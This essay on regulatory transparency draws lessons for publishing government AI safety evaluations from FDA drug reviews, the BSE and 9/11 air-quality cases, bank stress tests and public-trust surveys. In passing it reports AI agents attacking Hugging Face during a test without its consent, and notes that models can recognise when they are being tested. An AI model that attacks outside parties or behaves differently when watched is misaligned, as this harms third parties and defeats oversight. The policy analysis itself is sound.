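### Aducanumab, 2020 to 2021

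Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, but researchers disagreed about whether this slowed the disease. Biogen ran two nearly identical late-stage trials and stopped both in March 2019, after an early analysis suggested they would fail. After analyzing more data, the company reported that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than patients on a placebo. In the other trial, the high-dose patients had done slightly worse than the placebo group.

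An FDA committee met to consider the drug on 6 November 2020. Unusually, the agency and Biogen had written the briefing paper together, and most of it argued that the successful trial was persuasive. An appendix contained a review by an FDA statistician, Tristan Massie, who thought the evidence did not show that the drug worked. The public could therefore read before the meeting that one trial had failed and that FDA staff disagreed about the other.

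The FDA asked whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

On 7 June 2021 the FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval, a route it had not asked the committee about. Accelerated approval allows a drug onto the market because it improves a stand-in measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The FDA used amyloid as the stand-in, although one of its officials had told the committee that it was not using amyloid that way. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on the study by Daval and colleagues. The FDA published its internal reviews the same month, and they showed that the head of its biostatistics office had also opposed approval.

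The public could see the failed trial, the dissents, the vote and the agency's reasons for overruling it. But the FDA did not have to publish its new argument before acting on it, or let the committee respond. The public also could not see how closely the agency had worked with Biogen. Congressional investigators reported in December 2022 that the two had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year, and that the FDA had not properly recorded all of them.

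The published evidence still mattered after the FDA approved Biogen's drug. Several large hospitals refused to give it to patients. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for it only in clinical trials, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug. People outside the FDA could read the evidence and decline to buy, which isn't possible with an AI model that only its developer's staff use.

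### What the memos let outsiders find

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, led the best-known study to use the memos. It appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 and covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. Turner and his colleagues treated the FDA's reviews as the complete list of trials and searched the journals for each one.

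The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, meaning that the drug had clearly beaten the placebo. The companies' results had a much better record in print:

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The drugs also looked more effective in the articles than they were. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reuses the data and shows that every drug's estimated effect was 10% to 41% smaller in the FDA's figures. The drugs still beat placebo when Turner's team pooled the FDA's data, so the study doesn't show that antidepressants are useless.

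This goes further in one respect than METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, whose readers have to accept METR's word about the private evidence. Turner's team were outsiders with no access to the companies, and anyone could repeat their comparison. The comparison worked because the FDA had a full list of trials and had written down its view of each before anyone thought of comparing them with the journals. It also took a long time, and by then the oldest drug in the study had been on sale for 20 years.

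*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compares journal reports with the regulator's files for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals faithfully reported all 15 positive trials but only seven of the 15 negative ones (47%). For older drugs, they faithfully reported 11% of negative trials, slightly more than the 8% implied by the 2008 counts. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect halved, from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones, on a standard scale where the newer drugs' true effect was 0.24.

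Turner and colleagues mention two changes that could explain the improvement: the registration of trials from 2005 and a duty to report results from 2007. Both came in over the same period, so the study can't separate their effects from other causes, and it covers few trials of one class of drug. Selective publication also continued. Journals published both positive trials of one newer drug, vilazodone, but none of the five negative ones, so their readers would have seen two successes in two trials, while the FDA's files showed two in seven.

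The method works only for drugs the FDA has approved. If a company had tested an antidepressant in six trials and failed to win approval, Turner's team would have had no package to read.

### The letters about rejected drugs

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing what is wrong. For decades it kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug. Its rules kept even the existence of an application secret unless the company had announced it. The law lets people request safety and effectiveness data on a drug that its maker has abandoned, but a company can object that it is still working on the drug.

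Investors and patients therefore learned about rejections mostly from the companies. In a 2015 *BMJ* paper, Peter Lurie and colleagues, who then worked at the FDA and could read the letters, compared 61 of them with the companies' press releases. The releases covered only 93 of the 687 reasons the FDA had given, or 14%. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 the release matched none of the FDA's reasons. Thirty-two letters called for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, and companies left this out about 40% of the time. Seven letters mentioned a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, but only one press release did.

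Companies disclosed even less at an earlier stage, when the FDA can refuse to start reviewing an application that is too incomplete. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies had disclosed only 16 of 103 such refusals and 35 of the 644 reasons for them. Both studies came from FDA staff, because nobody else had the letters.

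In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing the agency's rejection letters, but the agency did not act on the proposal. Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner writes in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* that Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, later blamed the staff time needed to redact the letters, not objections from industry. That explanation is plausible for an agency with thousands of documents to clear, and it should worry anyone planning something similar for AI with a much smaller staff.

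On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters and called it "radical transparency". Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*, pointed out that all of them concerned drugs the agency had since approved, and that most were already in the approval packages. The real change came that September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones as it issued them.

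The FDA paused publication of its drug rejection letters in April 2026 after a law firm, acting for an unnamed drug company, petitioned it to give companies more say and to redact more carefully. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*, the petition listed published letters that still contained confidential details. The agency confirmed the pause in July, then posted 14 more letters days later. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported signs of another pause. But by 2 December two letters from mid-November were online, according to *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026).

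The petitioner reasonably wants companies to have ten days to object before the FDA publishes a letter. The European Commission gives AI developers a week in similar circumstances. A lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert* argues that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own rules. The agency has proposed changing those rules, and its former head asked Congress for explicit authority to publish. Until the rules change or Congress grants that authority, a commissioner can stop publishing the letters at will. A commissioner can't do the same with approval packages, because a statute requires their publication.

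Companies do seem to be more careful about what they say. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the bank TD Cowen, told BioSpace that they now give more detail about rejections, though she had seen no formal measurement. BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* also mentions one company that published its own letter alongside the bad news. Many of the letters are heavily redacted, and BioSpace found that readers had to download a zipped folder and sort through the files. Even so, a company has less room to misrepresent a rejection if it expects investors to read the original letter.

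European regulators are more consistent, publishing on the same timetable whether they approve or refuse a drug. After a committee recommends refusing a drug, they publish a short explanation that Friday and the full documents two weeks after the final decision, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills News.

### What an AI version would need

Existing AI laws contain parts of this system, but none requires companies to hand over the evidence and also requires officials to publish their assessment of it. Copying the whole system would take five things.

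| | In drug regulation | An AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory submission | A company cannot sell a new drug without an application | A developer cannot release a model, or use it widely inside the company, without submitting a file |
| A defined file | Full reports of all trials, which the company planned in advance, with patient data | All formal safety tests, which the developer registered in advance, with transcripts, incident records and monitoring logs |
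| Reanalysis | FDA statisticians rerun the company's analysis | Government testers rescore the transcripts and repeat a sample of tests on a frozen copy |
| A fixed publication trigger | 30 days after approval of a drug with a new ingredient | A set number of days after release or first wide internal use, whatever the result |
| A redaction standard | Legal definitions, which the agency applies | Legal definitions, which the agency applies, with a statement of whether the cuts affect the conclusions |

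The definition of what the file must contain matters most and is the hardest part to write. A drug company runs perhaps a dozen large trials of a drug, and a regulator can count them because each takes months and needs patients. An AI developer's staff can run hundreds of tests in an afternoon, many of them only to see whether the test works. If a law required registration of only the formal tests, a developer could experiment in private and register only those it expected the model to pass. Officials could reduce this problem by choosing some of the tests themselves or by also asking for the informal results.

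Publication should not depend on a favourable decision. The FDA's packages cover only approved drugs, and Lurie's comparison shows how companies used the agency's silence about the rest. An AI law copied from section 505(l) would have the same gap, and a model that a developer withdrew after a bad test might never appear in the public record. That could be the model people most needed to know about, especially if the developer's staff kept using it.

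The rules on dissent would be much easier to copy. A government institute could promise today that nobody may alter a tester's final review, that it will publish disagreements within the team, and that a director who overrules the testers will explain why in writing. CAISI and AISI could do this without a new law if ministers or officials were willing to bind themselves.

They could also hold public hearings where a developer and the institute present their evidence and outside experts question both. Joseph Daval told AJMC (2024) that advisory committees are valuable even when the FDA ignores them, because they make the agency explain its reasoning. The aducanumab case supports his view. It also suggests a rule the FDA lacks, that officials who want to rely on a new argument after the vote should have to put it to the committee first.

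Staffing would limit all of this. The FDA had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for perhaps 50 people. Fees from developers could fund more staff, as drug company fees do at the FDA, if the law fixed the amount and the developer couldn't choose its examiner.

### Where the comparison fails

An antidepressant trial compares the change in patients' depression scores with the change on a placebo. Before the trial starts, the company and the FDA can agree on the measure and on what would count as success. AI testers have no such agreement on, say, how many successes in a simulated attack make a model too dangerous to release. Aducanumab shows how much room for judgment officials have even with an agreed measure, and AI officials would have far more. Drug trials also keep patients from knowing whether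 they are taking the drug, so that their expectations don't affect the result. AI testers have no equally dependable way to keep a model from recognising a test.

**Models that change.** The FDA normally takes about a year to review a new kind of drug, or about eight months if it is urgent, including an initial 60-day check. In that time a developer may release several AI models and alter each one repeatedly. Once a drug is approved, its maker needs permission in advance for major changes, can make some moderate ones after giving notice, and lists minor ones in a yearly report. Something similar might work for AI, but it is harder to tell which changes are minor in a model than in drug manufacturing. A small amount of extra training can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer didn't expect, and new tools can make an unchanged model far more capable.

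Before a drug goes on sale, the people at risk are mainly trial volunteers, who have agreed to take it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in. If publication depended on release, the public file would have arrived after the attack or not at all. Drug companies must notify the FDA before the first human trial and report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days, or seven if they are fatal or life-threatening. An AI law could impose similar duties on internal use. But this is the most secretive part of the FDA's work. The agency generally won't confirm that a company has applied to begin trials unless the company has announced it, so the drug system offers no example to follow for telling the public about this stage.

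A full account of how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack might help an attacker, whereas a list of a drug's side effects would not. The FDA's redaction rules protect the company's commercial interests, and an AI version would also have to protect the people an attacker might target. A deadline for repairs would deal with a faulty safeguard, but not with a model that is very good at hacking or designing toxins, because the developer may not consider that skill a fault. The agency could publish its rating of the skill and the number of attempts behind it, and withhold the transcripts. Outside researchers would then have less to check than Turner's team, which had the results of each trial from the FDA's memos.

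## Why governments withhold or soften findings about risk

The FDA publishes its scientists' reviews of new drugs because Congress requires it to. No law requires CAISI or AISI to publish what they learn about a particular AI model, so officials and ministers decide whether to publish it, and they often have their own interests in that decision.

### What officials stand to lose

A report that a leading AI model is dangerous makes it harder for ministers to deliver the growth they have promised from AI. A government that both promotes the industry and tests its products therefore has a reason to dislike bad results. It can act on that without suppressing them, by keeping the testing budget small or asking for another round of review. CAISI, for example, is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business. CAISI's duties include both testing American technology for dangers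 and defending it against foreign regulation.

Governments also buy AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a government publishes evidence of a model's faults, people may ask why its own staff are using it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, said that if companies were building harmful capabilities that governments then used, "we wouldn't know". Outsiders can indeed see little, but that is not evidence that governments are using such capabilities.

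Officials may withhold a warning until they have a remedy because they fear causing panic. This can be an honourable motive, since a warning that nobody can act on may do only harm. The official reassurance in December about AI and cryptography may have been right, but officials might have said the same if the threat were serious and they wanted to give banks time to change their encryption quietly.

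Rivalry with China gives officials another reason to keep quiet about American models. A frightening test result strengthens the case for slowing down, which seems to help a competitor that may not slow down too. According to an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, the Trump administration initially favoured light regulation so that American companies could compete better with Chinese ones.

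Officials also classify things out of habit. The penalties are one-sided, as they are at the FDA. Someone who releases a secret can go to prison, while nobody gets into trouble for classifying a harmless document. The secrecy of the framework for reviewing new models may be an example. According to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, the best argument for it is that published criteria would show adversaries what the government doesn't check, but the administration has not made this argument in public. Officials with a good reason for secrecy usually mention it, so habit or convenience may explain this secrecy better than security does.

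The last motive is to stay on good terms with companies that can stop cooperating. The Next Web reports that an earlier American plan for a compulsory 90-day review of new models became a voluntary 30-day one, with collaboration replacing formal powers to evaluate. Suppose a developer gives an institute four unreleased models a year, and a harsh report carries a one in four chance of ending the arrangement. By publishing, the institute would lose access to an average of one model a year. An honest director might reasonably soften a minor finding to avoid that, and then do the same with the next one. AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks is some evidence that it does not always give in to this pressure.

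Officials can act on several of these motives without being ordered to. They apparently shelved NIST's 2024 red-teaming study because they guessed what the next administration would want. A former NIST employee quoted by The Decoder compared the episode to the political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco.

Governments sometimes have reason to exaggerate risks instead. Testers lose no access by criticizing a foreign model, and their criticism pleases domestic companies, so CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek needs careful reading, though parts of it were useful. A government may also want to hurt a domestic company it has fallen out with. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on military uses of Claude. When the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models that June, the danger it cited may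 have been real, but outsiders could not tell how much the quarrel had influenced the decision.

### British beef

A government's motives for withholding findings are hard to prove while its files are closed, but outside AI, official inquiries have sometimes opened them. In late 1986 British government vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). For most of the next decade ministers told the public that beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 they announced that people had probably caught a fatal disease from beef, and 178 people in Britain have died of that disease.

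The BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, published its full report and all the supporting evidence. It found that in the first half of 1987 officials restricted information about the new cattle disease, largely because they worried about exports and the political effect. The ministry responsible had to support farmers and also protect food safety, so it had much the same conflict of interest as a department that both promotes and tests AI.

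Officials at first expected BSE to behave like scrapie, a sheep disease that people had lived alongside for centuries without known harm. Evidence against this built up, including the death of a cat from a similar disease in 1990. According to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), the government did not conceal this growing knowledge, but it never told the public that the perceived likelihood of BSE passing to humans had changed. Some of its assurances that beef was safe also failed to mention that this depended on slaughterhouses removing the riskiest parts of the animal. In 1995, inspectors found that some slaughterhouses were not doing this properly.

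The Phillips inquiry concluded that the British government had not lied about BSE. Ministers believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist reaction. This is more worrying for AI than a conspiracy would have been, because a rule against lying would not have helped. An institute could publish every test score and still mislead the public by not disclosing that its own view of the risk had changed.

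The reassurances also failed to keep the public's trust. The inquiry attributed much of the public's sense of betrayal in 1996 to the impression that BSE could not infect humans. In 2000 Britain gave responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, separate from the ministry that represented farmers.

### The air in Lower Manhattan

After the World Trade Center towers collapsed on 11 September 2001, dust containing asbestos, lead and glass fibres covered Lower Manhattan. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested the air and dust and told the public about the results, but a White House body, the Council on Environmental Quality, had to approve its press releases. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003) compares the 16 September release with its draft and sets out the changes a council official requested, all of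 which EPA made.

| EPA's draft | What EPA published |
|---|---|
| Dust samples from Water Street showed higher levels of asbestos | New samples confirmed that outdoor air met workplace standards and was no cause for public concern |
| Seven samples contained 2.1% to 3.3% asbestos, and EPA defines anything with 1% as asbestos-containing material | The same percentages, described as "slightly above" the 1% trigger |
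| The samples raised a concern for cleanup workers and for people returning to offices near Water Street | Nothing |
| Nothing | A statement by the head of the workplace safety agency that it was safe to return to work in the financial district |

All the numbers survived the editing, but a level up to three times the threshold had become "slightly above" it.

Two days later EPA's head declared the air "safe" to breathe. The agency did not yet have results for several pollutants. Results for polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of toxic industrial chemicals, came on 28 September, and results for fine particles came on 4 October. EPA officials later told the inspector general's staff that "safe" had referred only to the long-term effects of asbestos on healthy adults who were outdoors and away from the site. Apart from the warning to workers at the site, the press releases generally did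 not mention these limits.

EPA's chief of staff told investigators that national security and the wish to reopen Wall Street had both played a part. President Bush's senior environmental adviser defended the White House's involvement on national security grounds, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *White House urged EPA to give rosy air reports*. EPA's acting head replied that such coordination was normal in a disaster and that the inspector general had focused too much on press releases and too little on the agency's other communications.

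She had a point about the other communications. The inspector general found no evidence that EPA had tried to conceal its monitoring data, which anyone could look up on an interactive map. An EPA draft evaluation also concluded that, after the first few days, the outdoor air was unlikely to have harmed the general public. Rescue workers fared much worse. In early results from one study, 78% of those sampled had suffered lung ailments. The official reassurance may therefore have been roughly right for most residents, though EPA could not have known that at the time.

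### Two sets of bank tests

Like AI testers, bank supervisors see confidential files and may cause a panic by reporting honestly. In early 2009 investors did not know which large American banks were close to failing. Federal supervisors tested the 19 largest against the same hypothetical recession, and on 7 May the Federal Reserve published each bank's estimated losses by type of loan. Ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. Nine of the ten had raised enough by the November deadline without new government money.

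Investors widely believed the results. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found that investors had mostly worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much, so the tests gave them new information. The New York Fed is part of the Federal Reserve, which ran the tests, but the finding rests on share prices, which anyone can check.

The European Union published its own bank stress tests in July 2010. Only seven of 91 banks failed, and none of them were Irish. By the end of November, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, which had both passed, were waiting for a rescue by the EU and the International Monetary Fund, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010). Critics in DW's *Stress tests* (2010) dismissed the tests as a "placebo" for the market. Prosser argued in *The stress tests that meant nothing* that they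 had undermined the confidence they were meant to support.

The difference was partly due to who did the testing. The American supervisors worked as one team and could compare banks' figures. In Europe, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) set common scenarios and methods, but national authorities ran the tests, and individual results came from the banks and those authorities. Olli Rehn, the EU's economics commissioner, admitted that countries had not all applied the method in the same way, according to EUobserver. He also said that future tests should cover liquidity, meaning whether a bank has enough cash if lenders and depositors withdraw their money. This was a serious omission because Irish banks were losing deposits that autumn.

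The Irish results also depended on a hopeful assumption. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Allied Irish passed on the basis that it would complete a €7.4 billion plan to strengthen its capital by the end of the year. If it didn't, the government might have to make up the difference.

I think the most important difference was what would happen after a bad result. The US Treasury had promised capital to any of the 19 banks that could not raise it privately, so officials could announce a shortfall without starting a run. The Irish state had guaranteed its banks' debts and was running out of money, so a failing grade would have damaged the government too. In March 2011, once Ireland had an international loan with money set aside for its banks, the central bank published tests showing that four of them needed another €24 billion. The central bank had hired an outside firm, BlackRock, to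 estimate the banks' loan losses.

The American tests were less clearly a success than they appear. The Wall Street Journal reported that some banks had negotiated their shortfalls down before publication. Investors may also have trusted the Treasury's promise more than the tests, and the tests might have a much worse reputation if the recession had been deeper. Still, the contrast suggests that AI testers will find it easier to publish a weakness the developer can fix than a dangerous ability that can't be fixed.

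### How well the safeguards have worked

Statistical agencies announce their release dates in advance, so a missing figure is obvious. Fixed dates work well against delay, but they don't protect the people who produce the figures. In August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published weak jobs data on schedule, and President Trump dismissed its commissioner the same day. Fixed dates also don't make a lenient test stricter. The lenient European bank stress tests, for example, were published on the promised date.

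The FDA's approval packages are the best example of findings published under a legal duty. Without such a duty, an agency can withhold results, as the Federal Reserve did with the bank-by-bank results of its 2011 stress tests. It resumed publishing them the following year, and the Dodd-Frank Act now requires a public summary of its regular tests. Officials can comply with a duty to publish and still soften the findings by designing an easy test. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) credits later European tests with providing an unparalleled amount of information, but criticises them for leaving out some risky banks and for a 2018 scenario that was not severe enough for some countries.

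**Inspectors general** are watchdogs inside American government departments. The EPA's inspector general obtained drafts and interviews that no journalist could have demanded, and published an embarrassing report while the same president was in office. But the report appeared almost two years after the September 11 attacks, officials from the White House Council on Environmental Quality chose not to meet the investigators, and drafts survived for only two of the press releases. Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the EPA's. A judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued.

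Days after the EPA report, Jerrold Nadler, a Democratic congressman from New York, called for a congressional investigation (EHS Today, *Congressman Calls for Investigation of EPA's 'Neglect and Lies' Following 9/11*, 2003). Republicans controlled Congress, and the former head of EPA did not testify before Nadler's subcommittee until 2007, after Democrats had won the House. Similarly, a new Labour government set up the BSE inquiry to examine what happened under its Conservative predecessors. Legislators can get simple facts more quickly, as when AISI's director confirmed to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

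On 19 September 2001, the day after EPA's head called New York's air safe, an EPA expert wrote in an email that dust with 1% asbestos was not safe, and that half a percent could be as hazardous as 20%. The public could read this in the inspector general's 2003 report. Under rules protecting dissent, like the FDA's, New Yorkers might have read it in autumn 2001. But those rules apply to formal reviews, and EPA was issuing press releases in an emergency.

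Foreign testers have little reason to protect another country's product, but they may have a reason to attack it. When France, West Germany and Italy restricted British beef in 1990, British ministers could dismiss this as protectionism because those countries had farmers to protect. The three countries lifted the restrictions within days. Britain's AISI has been the most useful second tester of American AI models, but in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from it, which showed that one government can interfere with another's checks. The European Commission may be harder to shut out because it has legal powers.

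A second test also provides less assurance if it relies on the same assumptions as the first. RTÉ reported that both Irish banks had passed a tougher test by their own regulator in March 2010, four months before the European test.

### What failures can teach

Governments hold inquiries when something has gone wrong, not when a reassurance turns out to be correct, so the published cases make softening look more common than it is. Suppose officials issue 1,000 reassurances and 50 end badly. They soften the evidence behind 40 of those 50 and behind 190 of the other 950. Someone who read only the inquiries into the 50 would conclude that officials soften the evidence 80% of the time, when the true figure is 23%.

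Softening would still be a bad sign. In this invented example, about 17% of the softened reassurances end badly, compared with about 1% of the rest.

Even thorough inquiries into disasters also understate the harm done by withheld or softened warnings, because nobody traces some of that harm back to its cause. A company that suffers a cyberattack, for example, might never learn that a government had tested the model involved and withheld the result.

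The beef and Irish bank cases show how governments soften findings, but not how often. The EPA case is slightly better evidence of frequency. The inspector general's staff began fieldwork in June 2002, before the agency had finished its draft evaluation of the health risks, and they found the edits even though that evaluation largely supported what EPA had told most residents. An auditor who checked a random sample of official statements about AI models against the underlying files, without waiting for an accident, would get a much better estimate of how often governments soften evidence.

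## Whom the public believes, and how it reads official verdicts

Few people will read a drug review, a bank stress test or an audit of an AI developer. Most will hear only that some organisation investigated and what it concluded. Their reaction depends on whether they believe the organisation and what they think its verdict means. Pollsters have asked a good deal about whom people believe, but the best experiments on how people interpret verdicts concern medicines.

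### Whom people want to test AI

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US non-profit concerned with technology and national rivalry, asked a nationally representative sample of US adults who should test AI systems for safety before release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. These figures total 157%, so many people chose more than one tester.

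Democrats and Republicans mostly agree that AI needs rules. In the same survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% each of Republicans and independents wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The parties differ more on whether the government has done enough. The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned 1,330 adults in early 2026 and found that 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

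Fathom (2025) reports that 56% of Americans trust independent experts to govern AI, with consistent support across party lines. Fathom campaigns for independent verifiers, so it had reason to welcome this finding, but Gallup's result supports the same conclusion.

Surveys disagree about whether Americans trust the government or AI companies more. The companies did better in Fathom's survey. They also did better in a 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, in which 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted the companies (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026). But when the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults in June 2026 whom they trusted more "to determine whether the model is safe", respondents chose the government over Anthropic by about two to one (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

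The wording probably explains much of this. "Tech companies" may remind people of products they use every day, whereas Anthropic was one company in a public dispute with the government. In Verasight's survey, 56% of people said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

Verasight also found that 89% supported compulsory independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. That question had no "not sure" option, which at least a third of respondents chose whenever it was offered. The 89% therefore includes people who had never thought about the matter and saw no reason to object.

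In spring 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) treats this answer as having no opinion, but some respondents may have meant that nobody on the list deserved the job.

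### Scientists and ministers in Britain

British surveys show a wide gap between trust in scientists and trust in politicians. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which set up AISI, has measured it twice. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) asked 4,947 adults online in summer 2024 whether they generally trusted various organisations "to act in your best interest". DSIT (2026) asked 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026 whom they trusted to provide accurate information about science and technology.

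For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, asked 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely.

| Survey | Question | Experts or independent bodies | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, US, 2025 | Who should test AI before release | 72% (independent experts) | 48% | 37% |
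| Fathom, US, 2025 | Whom people trust to govern AI | 56% (independent experts) | 35% | 50% |
| Verasight, US, 2026 | Whom people trust more to judge a model safe | Not offered | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |
| DSIT, UK, 2024 | Whom people trust to act in their interest | 76% (academics), 67% (regulators) | 38% | 33% (social media) |
| DSIT, UK, 2025–26 | Whom people trust on science and technology | 75% (university scientists) | 38% (ministers and MPs) | – |
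| Ada Lovelace Institute, UK, 2024 | Who should be most responsible for safe AI | 58% (independent regulator) | – | 58% |

AISI's staff are scientists who answer to ministers, so people might put them in either group. These figures suggest that more people would believe a finding if an AISI scientist announced it than if a minister did, though none of these surveys tested that.

The equal shares for regulators and companies in the Ada Lovelace survey don't mean that people trust both equally, since someone can hold a company responsible for a dangerous product without believing what it says. Younger people leaned towards the companies and those over 55 towards a regulator. Of all respondents, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, not just private companies, be able to stop the use of a product that could cause serious harm.

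There is less evidence on differences between British parties. NatCen, the research centre whose panel supplied the sample, says people across the political spectrum widely agree that laws would make them more comfortable with AI.

### What a poll can't tell you about an auditor

Surveys measure how much people trust someone, not whether that trust is deserved. Most people would probably have called Gujarat's pollution auditors independent, yet when factories chose and paid them, about a third of their reports of compliance were wrong. Most respondents would also count Faculty, whose parent company promotes Anthropic's products, as an independent expert. None of these polls told people who would pay the experts, what they could see or whether they could publish. The 72% in Gallup's survey is therefore a good reason to have independent testers, but it does not show that any particular tester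 should be believed.

The public's low opinion of ministers is not evidence against AISI's test results. Some people seem to distinguish between ministers and AISI. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a campaigning report based on a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults, says that 80% don't trust the government to manage AI, while 78% want AISI or a similar body to have "real powers" to make AI systems safe. Making AI safe is hard to object to, so the 78% figure probably overstates people's confidence in AISI itself.

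### What people think approval means

In 2011 two doctors at Dartmouth, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, published an experiment with 2,944 American adults. Henry (2011) reports in *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* that 39% believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. In fact the FDA approves many drugs that help only modestly or have serious side effects, if it judges that the benefits outweigh the harms.

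Schwartz and Woloshin then tested whether a short explanation would lead to better choices. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one that prevented heart attacks and one that had only been shown to lower cholesterol. One group got no explanation, a second read that lowering cholesterol doesn't always prevent heart attacks, and a third read the same text with advice to ask for a drug shown to reduce heart attacks. In the first group, 59% chose the better drug, compared with 71% in each of the others.

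In a second test, people chose between two equally good heartburn drugs, one that the FDA had approved that year and one it had approved eight years earlier. Without an explanation, 66% chose the new drug, according to slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The share was 47% among those who had read that rare but serious side effects may emerge only after more people have used a drug.

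The advice added nothing to the explanation in either test. This is encouraging for a body like AISI, which wants to inform people without telling them which model to use. But almost half of those who read the explanation about new drugs still chose the new one. Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) also notes that the choices were hypothetical. Because the main outcome was the choice of drug, the experiment doesn't show that people better understood what approval means.

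Just as lower cholesterol stands in for fewer heart attacks, a model's score in a simulated attack stands in for what criminals could do with it. Cherla found in a later experiment that learning about an unproven stand-in of this kind changed Americans' decisions about a drug by 14.6 percentage points, more than any other uncertainty tested. Learning that the size of the benefit was uncertain changed their decisions by 12 points.

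If two in five Americans misread a formal approval, many would probably misread "tested by AISI before release" as a safety certification, which AISI doesn't give.

### Seals on AI systems

Researchers have also tested certificates on ordinary AI products, with mixed results. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023) and found that a label increased both their trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. In *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally made no difference, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, though they understood this kind least.

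Neither study covered the most advanced models, and neither used a seal to convey unfavorable findings. Both measured whether a seal raises trust, which is useful to a company selling a product, but a safety institute needs to know whether people trust a well-tested system more than a badly tested one. A seal that raises trust in both equally would mislead the public.

### One page of numbers

Schwartz and Woloshin had already tried a drug facts box, which is more informative than a seal. It is a one-page table that compares what happened to people who took a drug with what happened to similar people who didn't. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) reviews the evidence for it.

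In two randomised trials published in 2009, some participants saw real magazine advertisements for two drugs, including the page of small print that comes with them. Others saw the same advertisements with a facts box instead of the small print. The first trial had 231 participants and compared two heartburn drugs, one much more effective than the other:

| | Small print | Facts box |
|---|---|---|
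| Knew that one drug was a lot more effective | 8% | 70% |
| Knew that the side effects were similar | 38% | 80% |
| Would choose the better drug if both were free | 31% | 68% |

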